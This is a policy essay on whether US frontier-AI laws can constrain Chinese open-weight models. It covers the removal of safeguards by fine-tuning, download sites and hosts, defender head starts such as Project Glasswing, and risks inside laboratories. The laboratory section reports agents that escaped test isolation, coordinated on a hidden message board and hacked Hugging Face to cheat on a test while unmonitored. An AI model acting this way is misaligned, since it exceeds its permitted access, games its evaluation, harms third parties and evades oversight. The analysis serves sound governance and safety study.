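California's SB 53 makes no exception for foreign companies. In the text that AGORA reproduces, a frontier developer is any person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model, and the definition doesn't mention where that person is. The definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for others to copy or modify, so publishing weights counts as deployment. Mondaq's *California's New Regulations for Developers of Frontier AI Models* predicts that the state will apply the law to companies that sell AI products there, as it does with other laws. The law would be harder to apply to a Chinese company that only posts free weights online and has no Californian customers.

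New York's RAISE Act is more explicit. It covers only frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, according to the text published by the New York State Senate, so a Chinese developer that sells access to a frontier model in New York will fall under the act from January 2027.

Many Chinese models may escape both laws because they fall below the compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that DeepSeek's latest models at the time did, although CAISI had found them much easier to manipulate than comparable American models. Neither statute mentions the compute used to produce training data. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) lists whether to count it among the questions that such thresholds leave open. If it doesn't count, a developer that distils an American model can get more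 capability while staying under the threshold. Outsiders also struggle to check how much compute a company in Beijing used. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to consider this problem when it recommends changes to the definitions.

The $500 million revenue test excludes more companies from the heavier duties. It counts affiliates' revenue, so Alibaba easily exceeds the threshold, but a start-up may not. Under SB 53, smaller frontier developers must still publish basic information about each new model and report serious incidents, but the law's civil penalties apply only to large developers. In its findings, California's legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and require further legislation.

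Enforcement is also difficult. California's attorney general can sue a large developer for penalties, but a company with no American assets or customers has little reason to pay. Neither California's law nor New York's lets a regulator withdraw a model because it is dangerous. New York forbids large developers to deploy a frontier model in the state without a disclosure statement, but the penalty for not filing one is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid share of the regulator's costs.

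American rules may therefore bind some Chinese developers, since a large one with a business to protect in the United States might well comply. The lender in Ohio could then read a summary of the model's risks before using it, and so could the criminal.

### Why can't anyone recall a published model?

Developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests late in its training. They give it examples of requests and suitable replies, and adjust the weights until it declines the dangerous ones. This tendency to refuse is stored in the weights along with everything else the model has learned, so anyone who has the weights can change it. A short round of further training on different examples can weaken the refusals while leaving most of the model's knowledge intact, and it needs only a tiny fraction of the original compute. The developer's filters and account monitoring don't come with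 the downloaded weights.

Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which small, apparently harmless changes made models less safe, and warns that standard tests often miss this. The Ohio lender could have this problem if it adapted GLM-5.2 to its own loan records.

Customers may also be able to remove a closed model's safeguards if the developer lets them fine-tune it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes research that did this to an OpenAI model. MacCarthy makes a similar point and concludes that developers shouldn't leave safeguards out just because they can be removed. That seems right, but the developer of a closed model has more ways to respond afterwards. OpenAI can close the customer's account, retrain the model or stop selling fine-tuning, while Z.ai has no control over a copy of its open-weight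 model on someone else's server.

Nobody can recall a published model. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from every customer in June 2026, but Z.ai could not do the same with GLM-5.2 even if the US and Chinese governments both demanded it. Z.ai could delete its download page and publish a corrected version, but people who already had the old version could keep it and pass it on, and those who wanted to misuse it would have the most reason to do so.

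A licence can forbid harmful uses, but the developer has to find violators and enforce the terms. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Meta, whose open-weight models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited this. Licences work better against companies with lawyers and a reputation to protect.

### Download sites and hosts

MacCarthy argues that a US ban on a dangerous model could reach its main distributors, which are download sites such as Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. He is probably right if Congress passes a law for this purpose. According to Stout, existing powers are much less suitable. The Entity List restricts American exports to named companies, but it doesn't stop an American from downloading a listed company's model. Export rules generally don't cover software that anyone can freely obtain. The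 emergency-powers law that presidents use for sanctions exempts informational materials, and courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok.

Stout opposes bans on open models, so he has reason to stress the obstacles. But Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026), which favours mandatory safety tests, also calls it puzzling to use export controls to restrict what American companies import.

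A download site would also have trouble finding every copy. Gomes reports that Hugging Face held more than two million public models by 2025 and that its users increasingly publish adapted versions of them. If the site removed GLM-5.2, it would still have to find renamed copies and models built from it, and foreign sites could keep offering the original. The journalist Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, expects that a ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers, while attackers abroad kept downloading.

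Hosts have more control than download sites because they stay involved after the customer signs up. The company that runs GLM-5.2 for the Ohio lender knows who is paying, can inspect requests if its contract allows, and can cut off the service. A court can order it to hand over records. Semafor reports that Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology, argues that safety depends on "who owns and operates" the server, not on who made the model. That argument partly answers fears about data going to China, but ownership of the server also matters for misuse.

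The size of a model also affects how much control hosts have. Even at half a byte each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.4 terabytes, more memory than any single AI chip has. A criminal who wants to run K3 therefore has to buy an expensive group of chips or rent one, possibly from an American company. But customers who rent bare machines can keep their requests private, and the provider may see little beyond their payments and how much computing they use. Smaller models need much less equipment, and some, such as GLM-5.3-Flash, can write working exploits.

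A large share of American use of open-weight models seems to pass through companies that US law could bind. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that in August 2026, 60% of the tokens requested by American users of OpenRouter came from open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter's customers aren't a representative sample, and its records leave out anyone who runs a model on private machines.

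For now, SB 53 and the RAISE Act give hosts no duties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers under New York's law. One clause of that law is less clear, because it sets a fine for "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" in New York without a current disclosure statement, and the act never defines "large frontier model". But the clause refers to disclosures "as required by this section", and the section requires them only from large frontier developers, so a host would have a good defence.

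This gap exists because legislators wrote laws about developers. They could also write laws about hosts, even when Chinese companies publish their weights. Those laws would immediately affect the Ohio lender's provider, but they would only remove one convenient way for the criminal to get the model.

### Rules on models and rules on uses

Most of the law that already applies to the Ohio lender does not depend on how the model was trained. American lenders may not discriminate by race and must give reasons when they refuse credit, whether they rely on GLM-5.2, an American model or a clerk. If the model's advice leads the lender to break these rules, regulators and rejected applicants can take action against the lender. The lender may have a contract claim against its host, but it will struggle to recover anything from Z.ai.

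This gives companies a reason to be careful with any model, including a Chinese one. Uren reports that DoorDash told congressional investigators it treats a model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted. It also checks model files against cryptographic hashes, a kind of digital fingerprint that can reveal whether a file has been altered since its publication, but not whether the original was safe. Uren found these precautions reassuring, and thought the House report on Chinese models was vague about which security risks were specific to those models.

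SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave ordinary liability law in place, since both state that their duties add to those under other laws. Neither lists a customer's misuse of a model among the violations that lead to a fine. An injured person can't sue under the RAISE Act, but might still sue a developer, host or business under liability law.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that rules on uses of AI can be at least as burdensome as rules on models, because every business that adopts AI has to pay to comply. They also think that rules on uses may miss the most worrying frontier risks, such as a model that deceives its developer during training. They would instead regulate the large companies that build frontier systems, chosen, for example, by how much they spend on research. This would avoid many problems with the compute threshold and suits risks inside American laboratories. But it would do little about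 a developer in Beijing, because it depends on having authority over the company.

A rule on uses is also hard to enforce when nobody knows who is using which model. The House Committee on Homeland Security found that much of the American use of Chinese models is hard to track. A business that buys Cursor, for example, may not realise that the tool's coding model is based on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. SB 53 probably doesn't treat a company as a frontier developer for adapting someone else's model, because its definition sets a threshold for the computing power that the company has used. Someone who only removes a model's safeguards is even further below that threshold.

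American laws against hacking and fraud also apply here, whatever tool the criminal uses. Prosecutors can charge people who attack American computers from abroad, but they usually need another government's help to arrest them. Criminal law also mostly punishes people after the damage is done. The threat of prison can deter some thieves, but it may not deter someone who wants to start a pandemic. Gomes notes that liability gives companies a reason to take precautions but does little to address non-commercial misuse.

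### Should the government review open models anyway?

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary programme in which AI companies submit their most advanced models for government review. At a closed-door meeting on August 4, the White House told American companies that Chinese open-weight models would be exempt from this review, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The exemption also covers American open models such as Nvidia's Nemotron and Meta's Llama, according to Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through safety tests*.

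MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks it is a mistake to exempt models from testing because their weights will be public. His best example is the American company Meta, which disclosed in August that its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 had escaped from a security test and altered another company's internal systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy argues that this business decision shouldn't spare the new version the same tests. If anything, the case for testing is stronger for an open-weight model, because the developer can't withdraw it after release.

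A review of a Chinese model would often come after release, but it would not need the developer's help, because anyone can download and test the weights. Just Security argues that the government's preliminary analysis of Kimi K3 is evidence that such reviews are feasible. It proposes requiring all models, foreign and domestic, to pass tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks before companies may offer them on the American market. If later tests found a flaw, the government could order a model off the market. American hosts would then have to stop running it and businesses would have to replace it, although private copies would remain.

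Advocates still expect several benefits. Hosts and large companies would avoid models that failed. Casual misusers would have to work harder to get one, which MacCarthy compares to how bans push other illegal goods onto the dark web. Defenders would learn what attackers could do with a model that was already public.

Critics reply that a ban on failed models would make little difference to determined attackers. Stoica's objection to restricting American developers, that malicious actors elsewhere could still get comparable capabilities, applies equally to such a ban. MacCarthy answers that people say the same about guns, yet governments have improved public safety by banning them. Guns are a poor comparison, since someone has to make and ship each one, whereas a file costs almost nothing to copy. He also mentions copyright infringement and child sexual abuse material, which are better comparisons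 because they too involve files. In both cases the law discourages many people but leaves a large underground supply. MacCarthy concedes that offshore companies and users are the real enforcement problem, and he proposes cooperating with other governments, including China's.

How much this objection matters depends on the type of harm. Losses from fraud and simple hacking depend largely on how many people attempt them, so a rule that deters half of would-be attackers could prevent a lot of damage even if the most skilled continue. With an engineered pathogen, one successful attacker may be enough to cause great harm. MacCarthy mentions a test in which a Chinese open-weight model, with its safeguards removed, answered a question about how to make poliovirus. The answer shows that the model no longer refused, but not that the instructions would work. If they did, keeping the model off Amazon's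 servers would provide little protection.

Gomes worries that restrictions could make matters worse by pushing users from monitored services to unmonitored ones. As evidence, Gomes cites a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. The survey shows that people break workplace rules when a tool is useful. It is much weaker evidence about banned models, because employees can open a public chatbot in seconds, while running a large model privately takes money and skill. The risk of displacement is probably greater for small models and would be lower if users had a good legal alternative.

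The administration's broader objection, according to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, is that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours. Five Democratic senators instead cited competition with China as a reason for a law making tests of the most advanced American models permanent. They argued that opaque, case-by-case restrictions could make Chinese models look more predictable to businesses. Their proposal would give American developers clearer rules but leave Chinese open models untested.

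Public test results would be useful whether or not they led to a ban. If a bank knew which attacks a new open model could carry out, it would know which defences to strengthen first, even against attackers beyond the reach of US law. But by November 2026 the federal testing centre, recently renamed from CAISI to CAISSI, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

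## If an open copy is months away, what can a US rule still achieve?

The most capable models are still American and closed, and comparable open-weight models arrive months later. American law can't stop a Chinese developer from publishing weights, but a rule that keeps dangerous abilities behind safeguards during those months gives defenders time to prepare. Rules can also reduce dangers that arise inside American laboratories before they release anything, which exist whether or not anyone can download a Chinese model.

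### Marginal risk and the preparation window

A rule against releasing a model's weights could prevent only the marginal risk, which is the danger the release would add to that from models already available. Suppose an American company wants to publish the weights of a model that writes good exploits. The release adds little danger if criminals can already download a Chinese model that writes equally good ones, but a lot if the best alternative is much worse.

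Marginal risk depends on the task and on the attacker's skill and equipment. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that one model may replace another well enough for finding software flaws but not for breaking into a network unaided. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised AI chips for running Kimi K3, which a state agency may have but a lone fraudster probably doesn't.

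Marginal risk is also highest when a closed model first gains a dangerous ability, because people without access to it have no substitute, and it falls as other developers catch up. AISI describes the months in between as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before the same abilities become available without safeguards. From its July tests, AISI estimated that this lag is four to seven months for hacking.

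A delay postpones harm and may also give defenders time to reduce it. In cybersecurity, a company can fix a flaw before attackers have a model that would find it. Delay may help less in biology. In Anthropic's July statement on open-weight models, Amodei worries that a capable model could quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while building defences would take years even in the best case. If he is right, a six-month delay would hold off such an attack for six months but leave the world hardly better prepared for it.

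### Who does a restriction delay?

Commey models this problem mathematically, with three groups: sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals; opportunistic attackers, who use whatever is easy to get; and defenders, including the many people who maintain software. If a laboratory withholds a model, sophisticated attackers and defenders look for substitutes. They might steal the weights, distil the model, buy access through an intermediary or wait for a foreign release. Commey assumes each group finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate λ, so the average wait is 1/λ and the chance of still having none after time t is e^(−λt).

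Suppose substitutes arrive after 5.5 months on average, the midpoint of AISI's range. About 58% of attackers would still lack one after three months, about 34% after six and about 11% after a year. These figures are only illustrative, because a real open-weight release reaches everyone at once. The share of attackers without a substitute would stay high until the release and then drop sharply. Commey acknowledges that the model leaves out such shared events, and that the lag between two release dates is not the same as the time an attacker needs to get a usable substitute.

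To compare attackers with defenders, Commey adds up the time each group has the capability, counting later years for less. The discount rate ρ sets how much less. Someone who has the capability from the start gets a total of 1/ρ. Someone who gets it at time T receives e^(−ρT)/ρ, which averages out to

λ/(ρ(λ + ρ)).

Commey's illustrative baseline assumes that sophisticated attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders at 0.70, with an annual discount rate of 0.35. With these values, attackers get about 2.09 discounted years of access and defenders about 1.90, out of a possible 2.86. Under the formula, restriction gives attackers an advantage over defenders exactly when attackers find substitutes faster.

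Restrictions on US models may well hold back some defenders more than some attackers. A state agency can try to steal a model's weights, which isn't an option for a volunteer who maintains a software library. Safeguards can also get in defenders' way, as when those on commercial models blocked Hugging Face's requests for help investigating an attack on it. OpenAI later accepted Hugging Face into a programme that gives vetted defenders fuller access (OpenAI, 2026), which is one way to reduce this problem without giving attackers the same access.

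But this result doesn't show that the laboratory should release the model. With the same numbers, immediate release would give defenders another 0.95 discounted years and sophisticated attackers another 0.77, but attackers may do more damage with each extra month than defenders can prevent with theirs. Opportunistic attackers have few ways to get a substitute, so release gives them nearly the whole capability. Nobody can reverse the release if it turns out badly.

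Commey then compares four policies: keeping an AI model closed, giving it to selected defenders before publishing it, publishing it with safeguards, and publishing it with minimal restrictions. With the baseline values, the defender-first policy comes out best, narrowly ahead of publishing with safeguards. The ideal head start for defenders is 1.72 years, but Commey warns against taking this figure as a recommendation because it is close to the two-year maximum allowed in the analysis.

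The ranking depends a good deal on the assumptions. Commey tried 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. Publishing with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, defender-first access in 31.3%, keeping the model closed in 18.3%, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. The table shows how four of the inputs affect the case for keeping the model closed.

| Input | Closed is best when the input is in the lowest quarter of its range | Closed is best when it is in the highest quarter |
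|---|---|---|
| Speed at which sophisticated attackers find substitutes, relative to defenders | 25.3% | 12.9% |
| Harm from opportunistic misuse | 2.5% | 38.2% |
| Other benefits of wider access | 31.5% | 6.5% |
| Losses if the closed system itself fails or someone abuses control of it | 25.8% | 12.7% |

These percentages aren't probabilities, because Commey chose the ranges rather than estimating them from data. Keeping the model closed was best in 7.7% of cases with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones. The exercise is more useful for showing which facts matter than for choosing a policy. Faster substitution weakens the case for restriction, as supporters of the futility claim argue, but the amount of opportunistic misuse matters more.

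The claim that US rules are futile is strongest when a sophisticated attacker already has an equally good model. Keeping the American model closed then deprives defenders of a tool without hindering that attacker. Commey finds that keeping it closed is worthwhile only if it prevents enough opportunistic misuse or irreversible loss to outweigh what defenders give up. Safeguards may deter casual users even if experts can remove them. The futility claim also doesn't apply to abilities that no open-weight model has yet.

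### What have defenders done with a head start?

A head start protects defenders only if they finish their defences before attackers get a substitute. If no public release comes first, the chance that a selected defender finishes in time is μ/(μ + λ), where, in Commey's notation, μ is the rate at which selected defenders finish and λ is the rate at which attackers get substitutes. If substitutes arrive after 5.5 months on average, a defender who needs two weeks on average has a 92% chance of finishing first, and one who needs a year has a 31% chance. A longer official window doesn't help much if attackers find substitutes by other routes.

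The largest real case is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on April 7, 2026. Anthropic kept its model Mythos Preview from the public and let selected organisations use it to find flaws in their own software. The aim was to give the software industry time to prepare (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). OpenAI set up a similar programme, Daybreak, for its model GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to The Next Web.

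In its first weeks, the project found far more flaws than people could fix. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Open-source projects, many of which rely on volunteers, fixed flaws more slowly. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* says the company will shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them and getting the fixes installed.

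Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August, and the model nearly matched Mythos Preview on one test of writing exploits. By that measure, Glasswing's partners had a head start of a little under five months. Around the time GLM-5.3 came out, Anthropic's public records listed 26,153 possible flaws in open-source software and 421 that maintainers had patched, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), a review for the security company VulnCheck. By November 2, Anthropic (2026) listed 37,966 possible flaws. It had reported 5,087 of them, and maintainers had patched 629.

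These figures look poor, but they are hard to interpret. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, because Anthropic's detailed ledger marks fewer flaws as fixed than Anthropic's summary does. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that neither count includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly repair in their own products. Those repairs may be most of the project. The number of unpatched flaws may also exaggerate the remaining danger. Garrity found that, among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical in severity, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used tool curl, examined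 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 were not security flaws.

The size of Mythos Preview's head start is also disputed. The security expert Bruce Schneier denies that it was better than other models at finding flaws. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complains that Anthropic asked for trust but withheld the details. If he is right, attackers could have found many of the same flaws with models already on sale, and withholding Mythos Preview prevented less than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic accepts that public models can find large numbers of flaws, but says Mythos Preview was better at finding the subtlest ones and at exploiting them. The exploit tests support the claim about exploitation, and in April Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete AISI's simulated network attack.

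A patch protects only those who install it. Anthropic reported a serious flaw in Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, and developers fixed the main version in mid-October with a four-line change. But two major distributors, Ubuntu and Red Hat, still listed their systems as vulnerable on October 31, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). By then a researcher had seen what seemed to be scans for unprotected machines. Publishing a fix also reveals to attackers where the flaw was, so slow installation can use up the time gained by finding it early.

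OpenAI also tried the defender-first approach on Linux. In October it ran an unreleased model on the system's core and produced 948 working exploits that would let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. The run cost about $1.2 million. OpenAI is reporting the flaws to the developers, starting with the most critical. Hackaday notes that during the ten-day scan, other people patched more than 100 flaws of the same kind and were publicly discussing about 300 more. Different teams are evidently searching the same code, and some may find the same flaws.

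From January 2027, Anthropic will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026). It concluded that flaws now stay secret for less time because other models are increasingly likely to find them too.

A head start of a few months therefore seems to have helped well-staffed companies a lot and volunteers much less. No American law required this head start. SB 53 and the RAISE Act make companies describe their precautions, but they don't require early access for defenders. Anthropic chose to withhold Mythos Preview, and a less cautious American competitor could have ended the head start sooner by releasing a comparable model with weak safeguards. A rule covering every American frontier developer could prevent that, and would be useful as long as American companies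 reach dangerous abilities first.

Commey suggests tying the length of a head start to concrete results, such as tested patches and the number of important systems protected, rather than to a fixed number of months. A rule could also require developers to offer vetted defenders access without the usual refusals. Gomes fears that restrictions drive users to unmonitored tools, and thinks subsidised access to monitored services would keep more of them under oversight.

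Closed models also keep gaining new capabilities, and each gain starts a new period before an open copy exists. In July, CAISI reported that four closed models on public sale had solved the simulated network that Mythos Preview had been the first to complete, and that Kimi K3 had solved it once. AISI has since built a better-defended network without deliberately including a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards. The typical successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

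The test was somewhat easier than a real attack would be. No security staff responded to the intrusion, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Still, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to revisit their risk assessments. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, defenders may have until some time in the first half of 2027 to prepare for a model that does as well and that anyone can download.

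### Dangers inside the laboratory

Everything so far concerns what outsiders can do with a model. A laboratory can also lose control of a model while training or testing it, fail to notice or report an accident, or let someone steal the weights. If an American company's unreleased system breaks into a hospital's computers, the free availability of Kimi K3 does not reduce the harm.

The clearest example is the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, with their safeguards reduced to measure their full ability. The models were supposed to be isolated from the internet, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they got out by exploiting flaws in an internal service for installing software. Agents (copies of a model working on separate tasks) also used that service as a message board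 to share discoveries and divide up work.

The agents were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from this group. The agents reasoned that Hugging Face might have the answers, and between July 10 and 13 they used exposed passwords and previously unknown flaws to break into its systems. Many had already found an answer that OpenAI's scoring program would have accepted, but they carried on because they wrongly believed they needed more.

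The research institute METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face directly over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some agents objected that the intrusion was unethical and refused to join. Others had doubts but went ahead after another agent told them to.

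A rule that applied only when a company released a model would not have covered most of this. The model that drove the attack was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell, although agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI had not applied the safeguards on its public products to these tests. It later found that the instructions and controls it uses for ChatGPT could reduce the model's tendency to attack infrastructure in this test more than 100-fold. It also had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

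SB 53 had been in force for six months by the time of the July attack, and it didn't prevent it. The law covers risks from internal use, but its duty to report incidents is narrower. Loss of control and theft of weights count only if they cause death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue about whether the July attack qualified.

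A stricter reporting deadline would not have warned Hugging Face much sooner either. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI told the company about its role roughly ten days after the intrusion. But OpenAI says its security team noticed the suspicious activity only on July 19 and linked it to Hugging Face the next day. The more serious failure came earlier, when the people who handled a related security problem in July didn't know that in late May an OpenAI team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission.

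Rules about monitoring and responsibility would address these failures more directly. A law could require developers to monitor internal tests of their strongest models and to name the people who can stop a test. OpenAI now requires monitoring of models' reasoning when models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI adopted these measures voluntarily, so it could drop them, and competitors don't have to copy them.

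Outsiders also need enough access to check what happened. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, notes that OpenAI decided which days fell within the incident under review. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They said that, apart from exceptions they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, but they were there by invitation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes that outside evaluators work permanently inside each frontier company, as bank supervisors sometimes do, with the power to report incidents. Anthropic has committed to this and wants governments to require it of other developers.

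Amodei says similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a group of similarly misaligned but more capable agents could take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a forecast by the head of a competing company, and the July attack caused little economic damage. But the attack showed that agents can break into another company's systems without anyone asking them to.

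Theft of weights connects these internal dangers to the preparation window, because a thief who copies an unreleased American model gets its abilities without waiting for a Chinese developer to catch up. The thief can also remove the model's refusals. In Commey's model, the rates at which independent routes give attackers a substitute add up. Suppose open releases alone would provide one after 5.5 months on average, and theft alone after two years. With both routes open, the average wait falls to about four and a half months. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why laboratory security rules can lengthen the delay even though such rules don't affect Chinese releases. The same security also helps protect the American lead.

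### Will Chinese laboratories run into the same dangers?

If Chinese developers are about half a year behind, their models may soon be able to do what OpenAI's did in July. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. On this view, because American monitoring rules don't apply to a test in Beijing, they make American laboratories safer but leave the world exposed to the same accident a few months later.

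Chinese law may not fill the gap. According to Commey, China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services for the public but not research or internal use. They would therefore not cover a system like OpenAI's research prototype. OpenAI found that its production controls made a large difference, but that is less reassuring when anyone can download a comparable model and run it without those controls.

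The strength of this objection depends on how likely Chinese laboratories are to cause a disaster. Suppose American and Chinese laboratories each have an independent 10% chance of causing one over some period. The chance of at least one disaster is then 19%. If American rules cut the American risk to 2%, the total falls to about 12%, even if the Chinese risk stays the same. But if the Chinese risk is 95%, the same rules reduce the total only from 95.5% to 95.1%. Anyone who uses this objection to dismiss American rules has to believe something close to the second case. Even then, the high Chinese risk would be a better reason to seek an agreement with China than to accept an avoidable risk in the US.

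The calculation also treats the two countries' risks as unrelated, although developers can learn from each other. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, and a Chinese laboratory can use it to isolate its tests better and watch for the same warning signs. If American rules lead to better methods of control and companies publish those methods, the risk in China could fall too. American law can't make Chinese developers adopt the methods, but they have their own reasons to want to control their systems. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, which suggests that at least one of them will make a small sacrifice for safety.

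Some safety knowledge is dangerous to share, because a detailed account of how agents escaped can help someone attack the same systems. Developers can share monitoring methods and general lessons more freely than working exploits. Developing those methods and testing them on more capable models takes time, and American laboratories currently encounter the problems first. If they don't find reliable methods before Chinese models reach the same level, American rules will have postponed part of the danger without making the later Chinese systems any safer.

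## Would safety rules cost the United States its lead?

Even a rule that gives defenders several extra months would not be worth adopting if it let Chinese developers overtake American ones. David Sacks has said that the US is only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts" (quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*). The strength of this objection therefore depends on how much a rule would shorten the lead. Laws like SB 53 would probably shorten it by about a week at most. Much stricter rules could shorten it by months, and so could decisions about chip exports.

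### From added cost to lost time

In late 2025, Scott Alexander estimated on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, how much SB 53, the RAISE Act and a proposed federal law would add to the cost of training an AI model. Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, already tested public models for dangerous abilities, on budgets that he put at $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a large company to do similar work itself. Since he expected GPT-6 to cost $25–75 billion to train, testing would add at most 0.1%. People at AI labs told him that most of the cost would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a figure ten times higher, or 1%. He added another 1% for the rules he expected safety campaigners to ask for next (outside audits and a way to verify where chips are), for a total of about 2%.

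Alexander assumed that the US has ten times as much compute as China. If rules add a fraction c to the cost of training, American developers can afford 10/(1 + c) times as much training as Chinese ones. If rules add 2%, the advantage falls from 10 times to about 9.8 times. It would disappear only if the rules made training ten times as expensive.

This ratio doesn't show how much sooner China would catch up. If a developer's usable compute doubles every T months, a developer that needs a fraction c more compute to train the same model has to wait T × log₂(1 + c) months longer. There are two reasonable values for T. The first is nine months, which Epoch AI finds is how long new AI computing capacity takes to double. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the leading American laboratories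 have 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which should by itself give them a 13-month lead. Sixteen is four doublings, so the second value for T is 3.25 months.

| Added training cost | Compute advantage left, from 10 | Time lost if T is 3.25 months | Time lost if T is 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9 | 1 day | 4 days |
| 2% | 9.8 | 3 days | 8 days |
| 10% | 9.1 | 2 weeks | 5 weeks |
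| 100% | 5 | 3 months | 9 months |
| 900% | 1 | 11 months | 30 months |

Chinese models trail American ones by roughly half a year, so the rules Alexander considered would hardly reduce the American lead. But if a rule doubled training costs, American companies could lose half or all of their measured lead, even though they would still have five times China's compute.

The lead in models is shorter than the lead in compute suggests because Chinese developers make up ground by distillation. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation recovers about half of the 13 months. A rule would have to add between 65% and 300% to training costs, depending on T, to use up the remaining 6.5 months.

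These figures assume that Chinese developers would not slow down, but they probably would too, because some of their progress depends on American models. If distillation always recovered half the gap, doubling American costs would shrink that gap from 13 months to 9.75 and the measured lead from 6.5 months to about 4.9.

### How reliable is the estimate?

Alexander's 1% is an educated guess, and it depends heavily on how much a training run costs. For a developer that spends $1 billion on a model, the same $25 million of testing would add 2.5%. With the same tenfold allowance for staff and delay, that would rise to 25%, or one to three months by the method above. However, the largest developers were already testing for these dangers before SB 53 took effect, so the law accounts for only part of this spending.

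A safety rule could also do more harm than its dollar cost implies if it took up the time of top AI researchers. Alexander mentions that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made job offers of up to $1 billion to individual researchers, which suggests that the best ones are harder to find than money. But SB 53 mostly creates work for evaluators, security staff and lawyers.

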